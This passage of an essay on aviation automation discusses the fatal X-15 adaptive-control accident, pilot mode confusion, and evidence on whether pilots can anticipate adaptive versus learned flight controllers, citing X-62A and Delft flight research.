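Even so, the flight had gone wrong before the oscillation started. According to NASA's account, the accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft turn far off its heading because of distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. The instruments were working, but the board found that the electrical disturbance had made the control system less effective and added to his workload, and that the adaptive system then caused the break-up.

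The misread display may have involved mode confusion. At high altitude, X-15 pilots usually switched one bar on the main attitude display from sideslip, the sideways angle of the airflow, to heading error. Such a bar has modes, like the A320's descent dial at Strasbourg, even if the flight controller does not. If Adams misread an indicator of this kind, the accident combined traditional mode confusion with a failure of a continuously changing controller.

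Orr, who co-wrote the 2014 review, told NASA (2015) that engineers had considered several of the faults, including the oscillation, harmless on their own. The faults became fatal in combination. An operator who had learned about each fault separately would have had little basis for predicting their combined effect.

A gauge of remaining control could have warned the 747's crew, but it would probably have alerted Adams too late, because the oscillation began only seven seconds after he left the spin. A network whose weights stay fixed in flight has no gain that could rise too high in this way. It could still move the control surfaces to their limits, and a recurrent network could respond differently after a disturbance the pilot had not noticed.

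### Stabilisation and tactical choice

The X-15 pilots and the people in the laboratory had to anticipate different things. The X-15's adaptive system mainly stabilised the aircraft, damping unwanted motion and producing the response the pilot asked for. The agent in the war game made tactical choices, such as which target to attack. For an aircraft, tactical choices include whether to pass above or below another aircraft and whether to continue an approach or turn away.

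Pilots feel stabilisation in how the aircraft handles. They learn how the aircraft responds within seconds and can correct a response that is slightly wrong, so they hardly need names for what the controller is doing. But they need to know the controller's tactical choices in advance, because by the time they see one the aircraft may already be descending towards traffic.

The evidence tentatively supports different answers for adaptive and learned controllers. A continuously changing controller handled well on most of the X-15's flights without displaying its gain to pilots, and it was better than a fixed controller in thin air. People predicted a learned agent's choices no better than chance in some situations, and explanations did not reliably help them.

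However, the two groups also differed in skill and in what researchers measured. The X-15 pilots were highly trained and chose the manoeuvres themselves, while the laboratory participants were mostly students watching an unfamiliar machine. A handling rating measures how well an aircraft does what its pilot wants, and a pilot could give a good rating without being able to predict what would happen after the next failure. Test pilots might have predicted the war game's agent better than students did, although experience with such games did not help.

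Flights of learned controllers with pilots aboard could help separate these explanations. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tested learning-based stabilisation on a Cessna Citation. Learned policies have also flown mock dogfights in the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots ready to take over. Neither programme appears to have published scores for how accurately its pilots predicted the controller. Researchers could collect such scores in the X-62A by asking the safety pilot before each engagement which way the aircraft would turn.

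The division is also not clean. The moon-landing network was steadying a spacecraft, but its unusual route made the outcome hard to judge. On the X-15, the pilot had little need to predict what the stabilisation would do until the tail surfaces reached their limits, when he suddenly had to know how much control was left.
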